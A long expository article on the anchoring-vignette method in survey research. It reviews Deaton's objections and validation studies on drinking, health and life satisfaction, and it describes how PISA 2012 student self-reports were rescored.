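In *Comparing Life Satisfaction* (2009), the same economists found that four parts of life describe overall satisfaction well in both the United States and the Netherlands. Family and social contacts matter most, followed by work or daily activities and health, with income last. American and Dutch response styles also differed in this study. A later paper, *Are Americans Really Less Happy With Their Incomes?* (2011), covers only satisfaction with income. Americans were clearly less satisfied than the Dutch in the raw data, but after the vignette correction the two distributions were essentially the same.

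### Deaton's objections

The economist Angus Deaton questioned whether the vignettes could support such conclusions. *Comment on "Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias in Europe and the United States"* (Deaton 2011) was a reply to a chapter by Kapteyn and colleagues that compared Americans with Europeans. The two groups rated their own disability similarly, but Americans rated the people in the vignettes as less disabled. Kapteyn and colleagues concluded that Americans apply a tougher standard to everyone, including themselves, and so must really be more disabled than Europeans.

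Deaton's alternative is that Americans are tougher only on other people. Suppose both groups rate their own disability at 40 out of 100 on average, but Europeans rate a vignette at 60 and Americans rate it at 50. These ratings fit both explanations. If Americans take 10 points off every rating, their own 40 equals a European 50. If they take 10 points off only when judging other people, the two groups are equally disabled and the correction creates a difference where none exists.

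The correction therefore requires response consistency, which Deaton sees as depending on empathy. The comparison would still hold if people in both countries fell short of response consistency by the same amount, because the shortfalls would cancel. Deaton knew of no evidence on whether empathy differs between countries, and he thought that assuming response consistency was no safer than assuming that uncorrected self-reports are comparable. Researchers could add vignettes to measure empathy, but these would need vignettes of their own, "and so on ad infinitum".

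Deaton considered the two interpretations equally plausible. The Dutch and American results by condition are weak evidence against a general lack of American sympathy, which should have lowered ratings of heart patients as much as ratings of people with emotional problems. But sympathy can also vary by condition. Deaton remarked that different cultures recognise different disabilities, and that people in Scotland use the word "depression" for the weather.

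A second premise is that people can imagine a condition they don't have. Before having a hip replaced, Deaton noticed that even people who tried hard to understand had little idea how disabling the problem was. Since the operation, Deaton has felt more sympathy for other people's joint pain. People also don't reliably remember what a past condition was like. In a study Deaton cites, former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. If experience changes how people see a vignette, vignette equivalence fails. It can also fail in translation, since "happy" and "heureux" are dictionary equivalents that English and French speakers use differently.

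Benjamin and colleagues list another objection from Deaton and others, that respondents may fill in unstated details from their own lives. Carry's description does not mention her doctor, her neighbours or her town. Suppose living in Denmark really adds 8 points to anyone's satisfaction, and Danes picture Carry in Denmark while Italians picture her in Italy. Danes will then rate both themselves and Carry 8 points higher, and the correction will remove this real advantage as if it were generous use of the scale.

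There is some evidence that readers make assumptions beyond what is written in a vignette. Kapteyn and colleagues randomly gave the people in their vignettes male or female names, and respondents of both sexes rated the men as more disabled than women with the same symptoms.

Angelini and colleagues considered one version of the problem, that John's troubles might seem lighter in a country with a generous welfare state. They pointed out that twice as many Czechs as Swedes rated John as satisfied, and that ratings also differed between countries with similar institutions, such as Italy and Spain. The welfare state is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but people might still supply other details, such as how close a family usually is.

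### People who resemble John

Researchers can test response consistency by checking whether people rate themselves as they rate a vignette that matches their own life. Deaton proposed a test of this kind, in which people would rate others with exactly their own condition.

Angelini and colleagues tried something similar by selecting respondents who were more and more like John. They started with men aged 65 to 75, whose ratings of themselves and of John had a correlation of only 0.09. They ended with widowers aged 55 to 65 who had children and grandchildren, middling income and wealth, no job and no serious difficulty with everyday activities. The correlation in this group was 0.80. The result for Carry was similar.

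The rise is encouraging, but the final group was very small, and a correlation can miss the kind of failure Deaton had in mind. If four widowers rate John at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and themselves at 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though each puts himself a full category above a man in his own position. A stricter test would compare the average self-rating with the average rating of John in each country. A gap of the same size everywhere would not affect the country ranking, but a gap in Denmark and none in Italy would distort it. Even a perfect result would show only that people judge lives like their own consistently, and a healthy 50-year-old might still misjudge John's.

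### Different weights for family, health and money

When a question is broad, people may disagree about which of two lives is better, as well as about what number to give each. In an invented example, two respondents both rate John's family life at 90 out of 100 and the rest of his life at 40. They both rate Carry, whose description mentions no children, at 50 for family and 70 for the rest. But the first respondent gives family a weight of 20%, and the second gives it 60%.

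| Weight on family | John | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 66 |
| 60% | 70 | 58 |

Both respondents turn their judgements into numbers in the same way, but their ratings put John and Carry in opposite orders, so no shift or positive stretch can turn one row into the other. A researcher who uses the first respondent as the reference rater will conclude that the second rates John 20 points too high and Carry 8 points too low, an average of 6 points too high. The researcher will then wrongly subtract 6 points from the second respondent's self-assessment.

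It is also unclear whose weights respondents should use. When people rate their own lives, they should surely use their own weights, and many researchers like the life-satisfaction question because it leaves the weights to the respondent. But the vignette question was "How satisfied with his life do you think John is?", so respondents had to guess what matters to John. Vignette equivalence requires them all to make the same guess.

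Angelini and colleagues found that about 92% of respondents ordered John and Carry consistently with the overall ranking, and at least 88% did so in every country. This suggests that few people weigh family so heavily that they rank John above Carry. It provides little evidence about smaller differences in weights, which can change how far apart the two lives seem without reversing their order. The order would also stay the same if all Danes saw both characters as better off than Italians did.

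People may also weigh circumstances differently when rating strangers' lives than when rating their own. Kapteyn and colleagues found that both Dutch and American respondents rated vignettes as if marriage added nothing to life satisfaction and as if older people were less satisfied. Yet married respondents were more satisfied with their own lives, and satisfaction rose with age. A correction can still work if everyone underrates marriage equally, because this lowers the vignette's level by the same amount for everyone. It becomes a problem if married people, who know marriage from experience, see the vignette differently from single people. Weights also seem to vary between countries, since life satisfaction rose more steeply with income in the United States than in the Netherlands.

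### What people think about when they choose a number

Researchers can't tell from ratings alone which aspects of life people considered. In *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) therefore asked 100 residents of the United Kingdom to explain their answers in interviews lasting 30 to 60 minutes. They divide the respondent's task into three problems: what to consider (scope), how to weigh it (ranking) and which number to attach to the result (calibration). Vignettes are meant to correct calibration.

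The interviewees differed widely in the period they considered. About 38% thought about the present, 12% about their whole life, and most of the others about periods ranging from the past few days to the past few decades. Older people were especially likely to consider their whole life, and some of them said they would give a lower number if they considered only the present, because their health was failing or their friends were dying. The choice of period also affects how people see John. Someone who thinks about the present sees a grieving man with a weak heart, while someone who looks back over 63 years may focus on his marriage and large family.

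Some interviewees mainly checked how they felt. Others went through a list, like the 30-year-old who counted a good salary in his favour and living with his parents against him. One person didn't think of health at first, then realised that it mattered a great deal but had been easy to take for granted. Even so, Fabian and colleagues judged that people's rankings of possible lives were mostly stable over time.

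The interviews also showed clear differences in how people used the scale. Many treated 8 out of 10 as the top because life could always be better, and one explained, "I think I would leave just a little gap in between". Others described similarly comfortable lives and gave them a 10. The interviewers believed that both groups judged their lives alike but the first graded more strictly. A vignette about a comfortable life could correct for this if the strict graders also rated Carry below 10.

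A woman with severe long COVID rated her life at 7, because she could again work part-time and walk her dog for 20 minutes. She said she would have given a 7 or 8 in 2019, when she regularly ran half-marathons, but that the two scales were "totally different". Her case shows that illness can change what a number means to the same person, and it fits Deaton's worry that sick and healthy people read a vignette differently.

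The percentages come from a first draft, and they don't describe the British population because the researchers chose interviewees for variety. Some interviewees may have invented reasons after choosing a number. A later account of the interviews, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, again reports that people use the scale differently and that major shocks seem to change what its points mean.

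### Narrower questions and newer studies

One reply is to ask about one part of life at a time. A question about satisfaction with income leaves less room for disagreement about the value of grandchildren, and a vignette can state an income exactly. But narrowing the question mainly helps with disagreement about how much each part of life should count. Deaton's objections about empathy and imagination concerned work disability, which is already much narrower than life satisfaction, and even there the answer changed with the type of illness in the vignettes. Researchers who want an overall figure must also combine the parts, which brings back the question of how to weight them.

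Benjamin and colleagues note that only vignettes about life satisfaction can capture scale use specific to life satisfaction, but these are also the most open to Deaton's objections. They add that questions about visible things, such as how dark a circle is, avoid those objections but correct only for general scale use.

Women often report higher life satisfaction than men despite doing worse on many objective measures. Montgomery, in *Reversing the Gender Gap in Happiness* (2022), found that this gap reversed after a vignette correction. *Life satisfaction around the world* (2025), a study of 65 countries, is more reassuring about raw answers. It reports that a scale made up of several life satisfaction questions measures largely the same thing across countries, languages, genders and age groups. That supports the view that people understand the questions similarly, but it can't rule out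 that Danes, for example, add the same amount to every answer, which would make them look more satisfied than they are.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares ways of improving well-being, interprets the evidence from vignettes and similar methods as showing that people use scales differently, but usually not differently enough to change whether an estimated effect is positive or negative. That is hard to reconcile with the gender gap, or with France overtaking Denmark. The institute's pilot survey of 128 people was too small to settle the question. The institute also points out that researchers have rarely checked whether methods with different assumptions give the same answer.

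## Drinking in Ireland and health in England: checking vignettes against other measures

Drinks can be counted, unlike life satisfaction, so people's ratings of their own drinking can be checked against how much they report drinking. In spring 2006, 3,500 students at University College Dublin reported in a web survey how much they drank, then rated their own drinking and that of invented students. Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2007), in *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales*, concluded that vignettes did a very good job of bringing self-ratings into line with reported drinking. The figures below come from this working paper. The later journal article, *Validating the Use of Anchoring Vignettes* (2011), reaches the same conclusion. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested vignettes about memory and mobility on older people in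 England and rejected both response consistency and vignette equivalence.

### Students and invented drinkers

Students who had drunk alcohol in the past year reported how many drinks they had on a typical drinking day, from "less than 1" to "10 or more". They also rated their drinking over the year as mild, moderate, some cause for concern, excessive or extreme. They then used the same scale to rate the drinking of characters called John or Mary, who each had a stated number of drinks on a given night.

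If response consistency holds, students should judge themselves about as severely as they judge a character who drinks the same amount. The table shows the percentage who chose "some cause for concern" or worse. The "matching drinkers" in the first row have one to four drinks.

| Drinks in the vignette | All students, rating the character | Matching drinkers, rating the character | Matching drinkers, rating themselves |
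|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 to 6 | 23.9 | 16.3 | 26.2 |
| 7 to 10 | 75.8 | 58.2 | 52.5 |
| 10 or more | 92.4 | 73.0 | 77.7 |

Heavy drinkers were more lenient than other students towards the characters, and they judged themselves with similar leniency. The two judgments match less well at five or six drinks, where 26% worried about themselves and only 16% about the character. This may be because the self-rating covers a year, while the vignette describes one night without specifying how often the character drinks that much. A student who has six drinks three nights a week has more to worry about than one who does so only at Christmas.

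### Three kinds of answer in one model

Van Soest and colleagues extended King and colleagues' model, in which thresholds depend on people's characteristics. Their version has three parts:

1. Self-ratings. Characteristics such as sex, nationality and parents' drinking affect a student's level of drinking through coefficients βs. The student turns this level into a category using one set of thresholds.
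2. Vignette ratings. Each character's level is the same for all students, who turn it into a category using a second set of thresholds.
3. Reported drinks. The same characteristics affect the number of drinks through coefficients βo. Everyone has the same thresholds here, because "5 or 6" is a number and not an opinion.

Response consistency makes the thresholds in the first two parts equal. A further assumption, called the one-factor assumption, makes βs and βo equal. Being a foreign student, for example, must then lower the drinking people rate by exactly as much as it lowers the drinking they count. The data can't determine the model unless at least one of these assumptions holds, so researchers can test either one only by assuming the other.

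The results for foreign students show why. Judged by the drinks they report, foreign students are 0.84 units below comparable Irish students, where a unit is roughly the standard deviation of the differences that the students' characteristics don't explain. Judged by their uncorrected self-ratings, they are only 0.22 units below. Under the one-factor assumption, their thresholds must therefore be about 0.6 units lower, meaning they start to worry at a lower level of drinking. But their ratings of the characters put their first threshold only 0.40 units lower. Either foreign students are stricter with themselves than with John, or they considered something besides the number of drinks when rating themselves.

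The vignette correction widened the gap in self-ratings from 0.22 to 0.57 units. This is a little over halfway to the gap in reported drinks, although the two measures' units are only roughly comparable.

### Seven versions compared

The researchers fitted seven versions of the model and compared them using Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which equals 2k − 2 ln L. Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers according to the fitted model. A lower AIC is better, so an extra parameter is worth including only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

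| Thresholds | Response consistency | One factor | Parameters | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | Yes | Yes | 46 | 37,136 |
| Same for all | No | Yes | 47 | 37,130 |
| Same for all | Yes | No | 69 | 37,115 |
| Same for all | No | No | 70 | 37,108 |
| Vary | Yes | Yes | 119 | 34,240 |
| Vary | Yes | No | 142 | 34,229 |
| Vary | No | Yes | 191 | 34,275 |

Letting thresholds vary between students lowers the AIC by almost 2,900, which is very strong evidence that the students used the scale differently. The best version of the model keeps the response consistency assumption but drops the one-factor assumption, which is the basis for the favourable verdict.

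The evidence for response consistency is much weaker. If the one-factor assumption holds, dropping response consistency adds 72 parameters and raises 2 ln L by 109. The AIC penalty for 72 parameters is 144, so the AIC favours keeping response consistency. A likelihood ratio test, the more usual way to test a restriction, rejects it at the 5% level because the improvement exceeds the critical value of about 93.

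Van Soest and colleagues acknowledge the formal rejection but plausibly attribute it to the one-factor assumption, because the number of drinks on a typical drinking day leaves out how often someone drinks. However, that assumption also made reported drinks a strict check on people's thresholds. Without it, a mismatch between reported drinks and corrected self-ratings is no longer evidence against response consistency. The study therefore shows that the students' answers are compatible with response consistency, but not that it holds.

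A less formal check also favoured the vignettes. When thresholds could vary, the correlation between drinking estimated from self-ratings and drinking estimated from reported drinks rose from 0.64 to 0.74. But both measures come from the same student, so students who play down their drinking in both answers add to the correlation. The researchers assumed vignette equivalence without testing it. Stating the number of drinks in the vignettes makes this assumption more plausible, and showing a random half of the students a definition of "a drink" barely changed their ratings of the characters.

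### Memory and mobility in England

Bago d'Uva and colleagues used data from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, collected in 2006 and 2007. The cognition sample was 1,782 people aged 50 or over, who rated their difficulty concentrating or remembering things. The mobility sample was 1,280 people aged 60 or over, who rated their problems moving around. The researchers merged the three worst answers, which few people gave for themselves, leaving "none", "mild" and "at least moderate".

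Respondents rated three characters for each subject. Mary mislays her keys or glasses once a week, Sue has to reread new recipes several times, and Eve can't concentrate for more than 15 minutes. Robert tires after walking a kilometre, David is obese and can't climb stairs, and Tom has swollen legs and struggles to walk around his home.

The survey also measured each topic in several other ways. It included nine scores from cognitive tests, which involved tasks such as recalling a list of words, naming animals for a minute, doing mental arithmetic and understanding a medicine label. For mobility, interviewers timed people as they walked eight feet. Respondents also said whether they had difficulty with 16 activities, such as climbing a flight of stairs or getting dressed.

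### The distance between two characters

Two or more vignettes are enough to test vignette equivalence, without any measure of health. The ratings put Mary's memory about 1.2 units above Sue's. A strict respondent will rate both women as worse off than a lenient respondent does, but strictness moves both ratings by the same amount on the underlying scale, so the distance between the women stays at 1.2. If graduates' ratings imply a distance of 1.2 and other people's ratings imply 0.8, strictness can't explain the difference, so the two groups must perceive at least one of the women differently.

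Bago d'Uva and colleagues chose one vignette as a reference point and let the distances to the others vary with age, sex, ethnicity, wealth, education and employment. The distances varied by more than chance would explain for both cognition and mobility, and in both they varied with education.

The test assumes that each person uses the same thresholds for every character. If people don't, the test may fail because thresholds changed rather than because people perceived the characters differently, but the correction is invalid either way. A pass is less informative, because the test can't detect a difference in perception that is the same for every character. If richer people see Mary, Sue and Eve as half a unit better off than poorer people do, the distances between the characters stay the same. This could happen if respondents fill in details from their own lives, which is Deaton's objection.

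Checking whether respondents order the vignettes consistently is an even weaker test. About 93% of respondents ordered the cognition vignettes consistently, and 95% did so for the mobility vignettes. For mobility, inconsistent ordering was unrelated to respondents' characteristics, yet vignette equivalence still failed the stricter test.

### Thresholds for oneself and for others

To test response consistency, the researchers estimated people's thresholds twice, once from the vignette ratings and once by predicting self-rated memory from the nine test scores. If the scores capture every real difference in memory between, say, workers and non-workers, any remaining difference in how the two groups rate themselves must come from their thresholds. Response consistency requires the two sets of thresholds to be equal.

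People under 65 who weren't working reported more trouble with memory and concentration than workers with the same scores, but they didn't judge Mary, Sue and Eve significantly more strictly. Bago d'Uva and colleagues had expected this, because people may overstate a health problem to justify not working but have no such reason to overstate a stranger's. The same pattern did not appear for mobility.

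This strict test depends on complete measures of health and on vignette equivalence. A weaker test compares only the distances between thresholds. Suppose a group's true thresholds are 0 and 1, and its members are 0.3 units healthier than their test scores suggest. The researchers will estimate the thresholds as −0.3 and 0.7, but the distance between them will still be 1. The unmeasured health cancels out if it's the same at every level of functioning.

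Because of the same cancellation, the weaker test can miss violations of response consistency. If people's thresholds are 0 and 1 when they rate themselves and 0.5 and 1.5 when they rate others, response consistency is false, but the distances between thresholds still match. Deaton's Americans, who might take 10 points off every rating except their own, would also pass the test.

The table shows the p-values, the probability of a departure at least this large if the assumption were true.

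| Test | Cognition | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette equivalence | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Response consistency, strict | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| Response consistency, weaker | 0.287 | 0.026 |

The weaker test for cognition was the only one that did not reject. People may use the same thresholds for their own memory and for other people's, in which case the strict test failed because vignette equivalence didn't hold or the test scores were incomplete. Or their thresholds for themselves and for others may differ by a constant amount. Vignette equivalence clearly failed for cognition, which makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't settle the matter.

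White respondents seemed much more optimistic than people from ethnic minorities about their own mobility and much more pessimistic about the vignette characters' mobility. This result needs more caution than the p-values suggest, because only about 1% of each sample was not white, roughly 20 people for cognition and 15 for mobility.

### Are the other measures complete and accurate?

Nine tests can miss part of what people mean by trouble remembering things. Someone may recall a list of ten words but keep forgetting appointments. If non-workers have more of these everyday lapses than their scores suggest, they are reporting a real problem, and the strict test will misclassify it as a stricter rating standard.

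Bago d'Uva and colleagues worked out which disagreements between the vignettes and the other measures could arise because those measures are incomplete. Both methods suggest that people over 75 have stricter standards for cognition, but the test scores imply a larger difference than the vignettes do. Incomplete scores could explain this discrepancy, because memory declines with age and scores that miss some of the decline would exaggerate the difference in standards. Incomplete measures can't explain the results on men's mobility. Men have fewer mobility problems than women, but they report more than women with the same walking speed and limitations, which suggests that men understate their mobility. If the measures miss some of men's advantage, men understate their mobility even more than the estimates suggest, whereas the vignettes suggest that men slightly overstate it.

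Accuracy is a bigger concern for mobility than for cognition, because all the mobility measures except the timed walk are self-reports. The researchers argue that yes-or-no questions about specific tasks leave little room for differences in scale use. A 2022 study, *Agreement between standard and self-reported assessments of physical frailty syndrome*, gives some reason for doubt. It compared older adults' answers with physical tests using kappa, a measure that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.34 to 0.54 for single questions about slow walking and only 0.13 to 0.16 for questions about weak grip. The English survey asked different questions, and random mistakes would only make the estimates less precise. But if women report difficulty with stairs more readily than men do, the researchers will misjudge both groups' thresholds.

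### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of statistical standard explains some of the disagreement. Van Soest and colleagues used the AIC, while Bago d'Uva and colleagues used likelihood ratio tests, which reject a restriction more readily than the AIC does when it removes many parameters. Under the AIC, the English results would be less damaging, but response consistency and vignette equivalence would still fail for both cognition and mobility. Dropping response consistency raises 2 ln L by 43.3 for cognition, just above the penalty of 42, and by 55.2 for mobility, against a penalty of 38. Vignette equivalence fails by a wide margin for cognition, where dropping it raises 2 ln L by 105.6 against a penalty of 40.

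The choice of standard also cannot explain how the correlations changed. In England, the vignette correction slightly lowered the correlation between self-ratings and the other measures, from 0.51 to 0.46 for cognition and from 0.42 to 0.40 for mobility, while in Ireland the correlation rose.

The difference in subject is a more promising explanation. The Irish vignettes state a number of drinks, and the students also reported their own drinking as a number. The English vignettes use phrases such as "often makes mistakes" and "some light household work", which people can interpret as differently as they interpret "mild" and "moderate". The English survey also told respondents to imagine that each character shared the respondent's age and background, so an 85-year-old and a 55-year-old who followed this instruction pictured quite different versions of Tom.

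*Ireland* and *England* differ in both subject and population, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2011) found that results varied by subject even within one study. They asked members of an internet panel to describe and rate their own health, and later showed them vignettes based on their own descriptions. This is close to the test Deaton wanted. The results supported response consistency for sleep. For mobility, concentration, breathing and affect, either response consistency or the experiment's additional assumptions failed, and further analysis suggested that the additional assumptions were more likely to have failed.

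The evidence is mixed on whether vignettes work better for physical conditions than for mental ones. In England, mobility failed all three tests and cognition failed two. But Bago d'Uva and colleagues cite a study of other European data in which the correction reduced agreement with objective measures for cognition but not for mobility.

### Tests in Africa and Asia

Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, applied the tests used in England to people aged 50 or over at eight sites, one each in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania, Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. They strongly rejected vignette equivalence between countries for both mobility (9,375 people rated the vignettes) and cognition (8,788 people).

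Within countries, vignette equivalence for mobility passed the test in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India, and failed it in the other four. But the sites in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa had only 105 to 213 respondents each, while the four where it failed had between 1,003 and 2,970. Small samples make real differences hard to detect, so India, with 1,307 respondents, provides the only persuasive evidence of equivalence.

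The test can also miss an unintended interpretation that people within a country share. In India, it didn't reject vignette equivalence for memory, although respondents on average rated the character with the most severe memory problems as slightly better off than the one with the next most severe. Such an interpretation doesn't distort comparisons between Indian men and women, but it can distort comparisons between India and Vietnam.

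Hirve and colleagues could test response consistency only in Ghana, South Africa and India, where they had measures such as walking speed and word recall. They rejected it at all three sites. The samples were small, with 40 people for mobility in India, and likelihood ratio tests with 24 restrictions are unreliable in samples that small.

### Characters unlike oneself

A 20-year-old with perfect eyesight may find it hard to imagine how a person with failing eyes sees. King and colleagues' model assumes that the random error in perceiving a vignette is equally large for everyone. Huang, Wang and Zheng (2021), in *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions*, let it grow with the distance between the respondent and the character:

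standard deviation of the error = σ × exp(α × (own level − character's level)²).

When α is zero, this is the standard model. Huang and colleagues estimated α at 0.031 from the vision ratings of 7,153 people in six countries. At that estimate, the error is about 3% larger for a character one unit from the respondent's own level than for one at that level, and 32% larger for a character three units away.

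This seemingly small change affected the country comparisons a lot. Without vignettes, Indians reported vision 0.72 units worse than comparable Chinese respondents did. The standard vignette model reduced the gap to 0.40 and the extended model to 0.09. Mexicans' vision was 0.09 units worse than that of Chinese respondents in the standard model and 0.17 units better in the extended one. Estimates for age, sex and education barely changed.

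The extended model fits the ratings much better, but Huang and colleagues had no eye tests to show which ranking is right. They note that the better fit might come from picking up some other failure, such as a lack of response consistency. When they used the standard model on 1,000 simulated people with α set to 0.05, the correlation between estimated and true levels fell from 0.79 to 0.64. With α at 0.02, it barely fell. The α estimated from real data lies between these two values. Because the simulated data came from the extended model, these figures show how much accuracy the standard model loses if the extended one is correct.

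Other researchers have tried to improve the vignettes. Bago d'Uva and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a character can do and how often problems occur. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) noted that surveys often violate the method's assumptions and tested pictures in place of text in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*. A 2026 study of older adults in Sweden, *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, used four general descriptions of fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life, on the view that vignettes about specific diseases are more likely to violate the assumptions. General descriptions spare respondents from having to imagine an unfamiliar disease, but they may also be more open to interpretation.

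### When the assumptions hold only roughly

The guide to anchoring vignettes argues that a correction can reduce bias without being exactly right, and the English estimates let us quantify this. The table shows how far each group's threshold for reporting no difficulty lies above the comparison group's, so a positive number means a stricter standard. The first column comes from the test scores and other health measures, the second from the vignettes, and the third is the first minus the second.

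| Group and comparison group | For oneself | For the characters | Left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition: aged 75 or over, against 50 to 54 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Cognition: under 65 and not working, against working | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Mobility: women, against men | −0.28 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Mobility: A-levels or higher, against no qualifications | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.28 |

The correction removes most of the bias from the comparison by age and about a third of it from the comparison by employment. It makes the comparison between men and women slightly worse. For education, it creates a bias where there was almost none, because better-educated people judged the characters' mobility, but not their own, more strictly. These estimates have standard errors of around 0.1 to 0.17, and any gaps in the health measures would also affect them.

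So a correction whose assumptions hold only roughly can help with one comparison and harm another in the same survey. Researchers can't tell which comparison it helps from the vignette ratings alone, since the older respondents and the better-educated ones look equally strict in the second column. Researchers planning to correct a large survey could give objective tests to part of the sample and check each comparison they care about against the results, as the English data allowed.

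Bago d'Uva and colleagues also suggest putting the vignettes before the self-assessment, the reverse of King and colleagues' order, since people who have just rated the person in a vignette may apply the same standard to themselves. They cite a study of political efficacy and economic class in which this order made the corrected answers more likely to show the relationships researchers expected, though that is weaker evidence than agreement with a timed test.

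## Students' self-reports in PISA 2012: what vignette scoring did to the results

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is a test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Students also fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes, homes and teachers. In 2012 the questionnaire included anchoring vignettes. He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017) used them to rescore the answers of 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions (*Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*). The rescored answers looked better by several statistical standards. Critics argue that some of these improvements would appear even if the vignettes corrected nothing, because rescoring puts the same vignette ratings into every answer.

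### A correlation that changes sign

Within a country, students who report more motivation or better teachers tend to do slightly better in maths. In *Correcting for Scale Usage Differences among Latin American Countries, Portugal, and Spain*, He and Van de Vijver (2016) describe how this correlation turns negative when researchers compare country averages instead. Latin American countries, for example, score below average on the tests and above average on self-reported attitudes.

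Maths scores and interest in maths can be positively correlated within countries but negatively correlated across country averages. Suppose two students in one country score 400 and 500 and rate their interest at 3.0 and 3.4, while two students in another country score 500 and 600 and rate theirs at 2.2 and 2.6. In each country, the student with the higher score reports more interest, but the country with the higher average score has the lower average rating. Its students may be less interested in maths, or they may give lower ratings for the same level of interest.

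The second explanation is the reference-group effect. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, start from the theory that people judge themselves by implicitly comparing themselves with similar others. A student who would be near the top of the class in Peru might be average in Shanghai, and would therefore rate the same ability lower there. *The reference group effect* (2012) applied this idea to PISA data from 53 countries, proposing that high standards lower students' academic self-concept (their view of their own ability) and low standards raise it. *Three Paradoxical Effects on Academic Self-Concept Across Countries, Schools, and Students* reports the same pattern in 68 countries, with lower maths self-concept where the country's or school's average achievement was higher.

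It isn't obvious that researchers should correct for the reference group effect. A student surrounded by brilliant classmates may really feel bad at maths, and a correction that raises the student's answer would hide that feeling. The case for correcting is stronger when the question is about something outside the student, such as how much help a teacher gives. The effect also needs more testing. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, which re-examines it with two large international surveys, calls it "widely discussed yet under-examined".

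### Six invented teachers

During planning for PISA 2012, the US National Center for Education Statistics said the vignettes would let researchers adjust answers to the attitude questions that followed. One set of vignettes was about how much a teacher supports students, and the other was about how well a teacher manages the class.

| Intended level | Teacher support | Classroom management |
|---|---|---|
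| High | Sets maths homework every other day and always returns it before exams | Has calm, orderly students and always arrives on time |
| Medium | Sets homework once a week and always returns it before exams | Has students who often interrupt, but always arrives five minutes early |
| Low | Sets homework once a week and never returns it before exams | Has students who often interrupt, and as a result often arrives five minutes late |

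Students rated on a four-point scale how strongly they agreed that each teacher in the first set was concerned about students' learning and that each teacher in the second set was in control of the classroom. They then answered similar questions about their own teacher. The rescoring used the rank recode from the study of China and Mexico, which replaced each answer with a code from 1 to 7 showing where it fell relative to the student's three vignette ratings.

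PISA had only these two sets of vignettes, but *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* examines 12 scales that were rescored with them. A student's opinion of an invented teacher's homework policy could therefore affect the student's scores on scales about quite different topics.

The vignettes were also flawed. He and colleagues point out that the support vignettes are mostly about homework, which the support questions barely mention, and that every vignette combines two facts. A student who thinks less homework is kinder could reasonably rank the first two teachers in the opposite order. The teacher meant to represent medium classroom management is punctual but has an unruly class, and it is unclear how much punctuality should count.

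About 25% of students put the support vignettes in the wrong order, and 17% did so for classroom management. For support, the share ranged from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania. These students came from poorer homes on average and scored lower in maths, by 27 points for the support set and 37 for the management set, on a scale where the standard deviation between students is about 100. Some of them may have been satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer without much thought, according to He and colleagues. In *Development and Use of Anchoring Vignettes*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15-year-olds and identified six causes of ties and reversals.

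### Comparability across 64 cultures

Early results were encouraging. In a 2012 field trial that He and colleagues describe, Kyllonen and Bertling found that rescoring students' answers with vignettes strengthened the positive correlations between attitudes and maths achievement within countries and turned the negative correlations between countries positive. But the trial used convenience samples of 200 to 1,000 students per country, and maths achievement was the only outside measure used to check the rescored answers.

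He and colleagues rescored two scales from the main survey, teacher support and classroom management, each made up of four questions. They first tested whether the questions worked the same way in every country. To compare correlations across countries, researchers need each question to be equally closely tied to the underlying scale in every country (equal loadings). To compare averages, they also need students with equally supportive teachers to give the same answer to each question, whatever their country (equal intercepts).

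The table shows how well a model with these restrictions fits the data, on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The rescored versions use all three vignettes. To meet the criteria set by He and colleagues, the index had to stay above 0.90 and fall by no more than 0.01 when they added equal intercepts.

| Scale | Equal loadings | Equal loadings and intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher support, raw | 0.979 | 0.873 |
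| Teacher support, rescored | 0.988 | 0.932 |
| Classroom management, raw | 0.964 | 0.885 |
| Classroom management, rescored | 0.986 | 0.937 |

Rescoring reduced the fall in the fit index from 0.106 to 0.056 for teacher support and from 0.079 to 0.049 for classroom management, but both falls were still above the 0.01 standard. Models that treated the answers as ordered categories fitted better. In those models, rescored teacher support came close to full comparability, but the index for the raw answers also fell by only 0.009.

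As in the 65-country study of life satisfaction, this kind of test can't detect whether students in a country shift all their answers up or down by the same amount. A better fit after rescoring is therefore only indirect evidence that the vignettes removed differences in how students use the rating scale.

### New rankings and new correlations

Vignette scoring changed the rankings a great deal. On the raw answers, the five places with the most supportive teachers were Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia. After rescoring with three vignettes, they were Shanghai, Macao, Singapore, Hong Kong and Kazakhstan. This successfully corrected for modesty among East Asian students, according to He and colleagues. The classroom management ranking was less stable. Leaving out the medium vignette replaced the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia in the top five with Kazakhstan,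 Hong Kong and Singapore.

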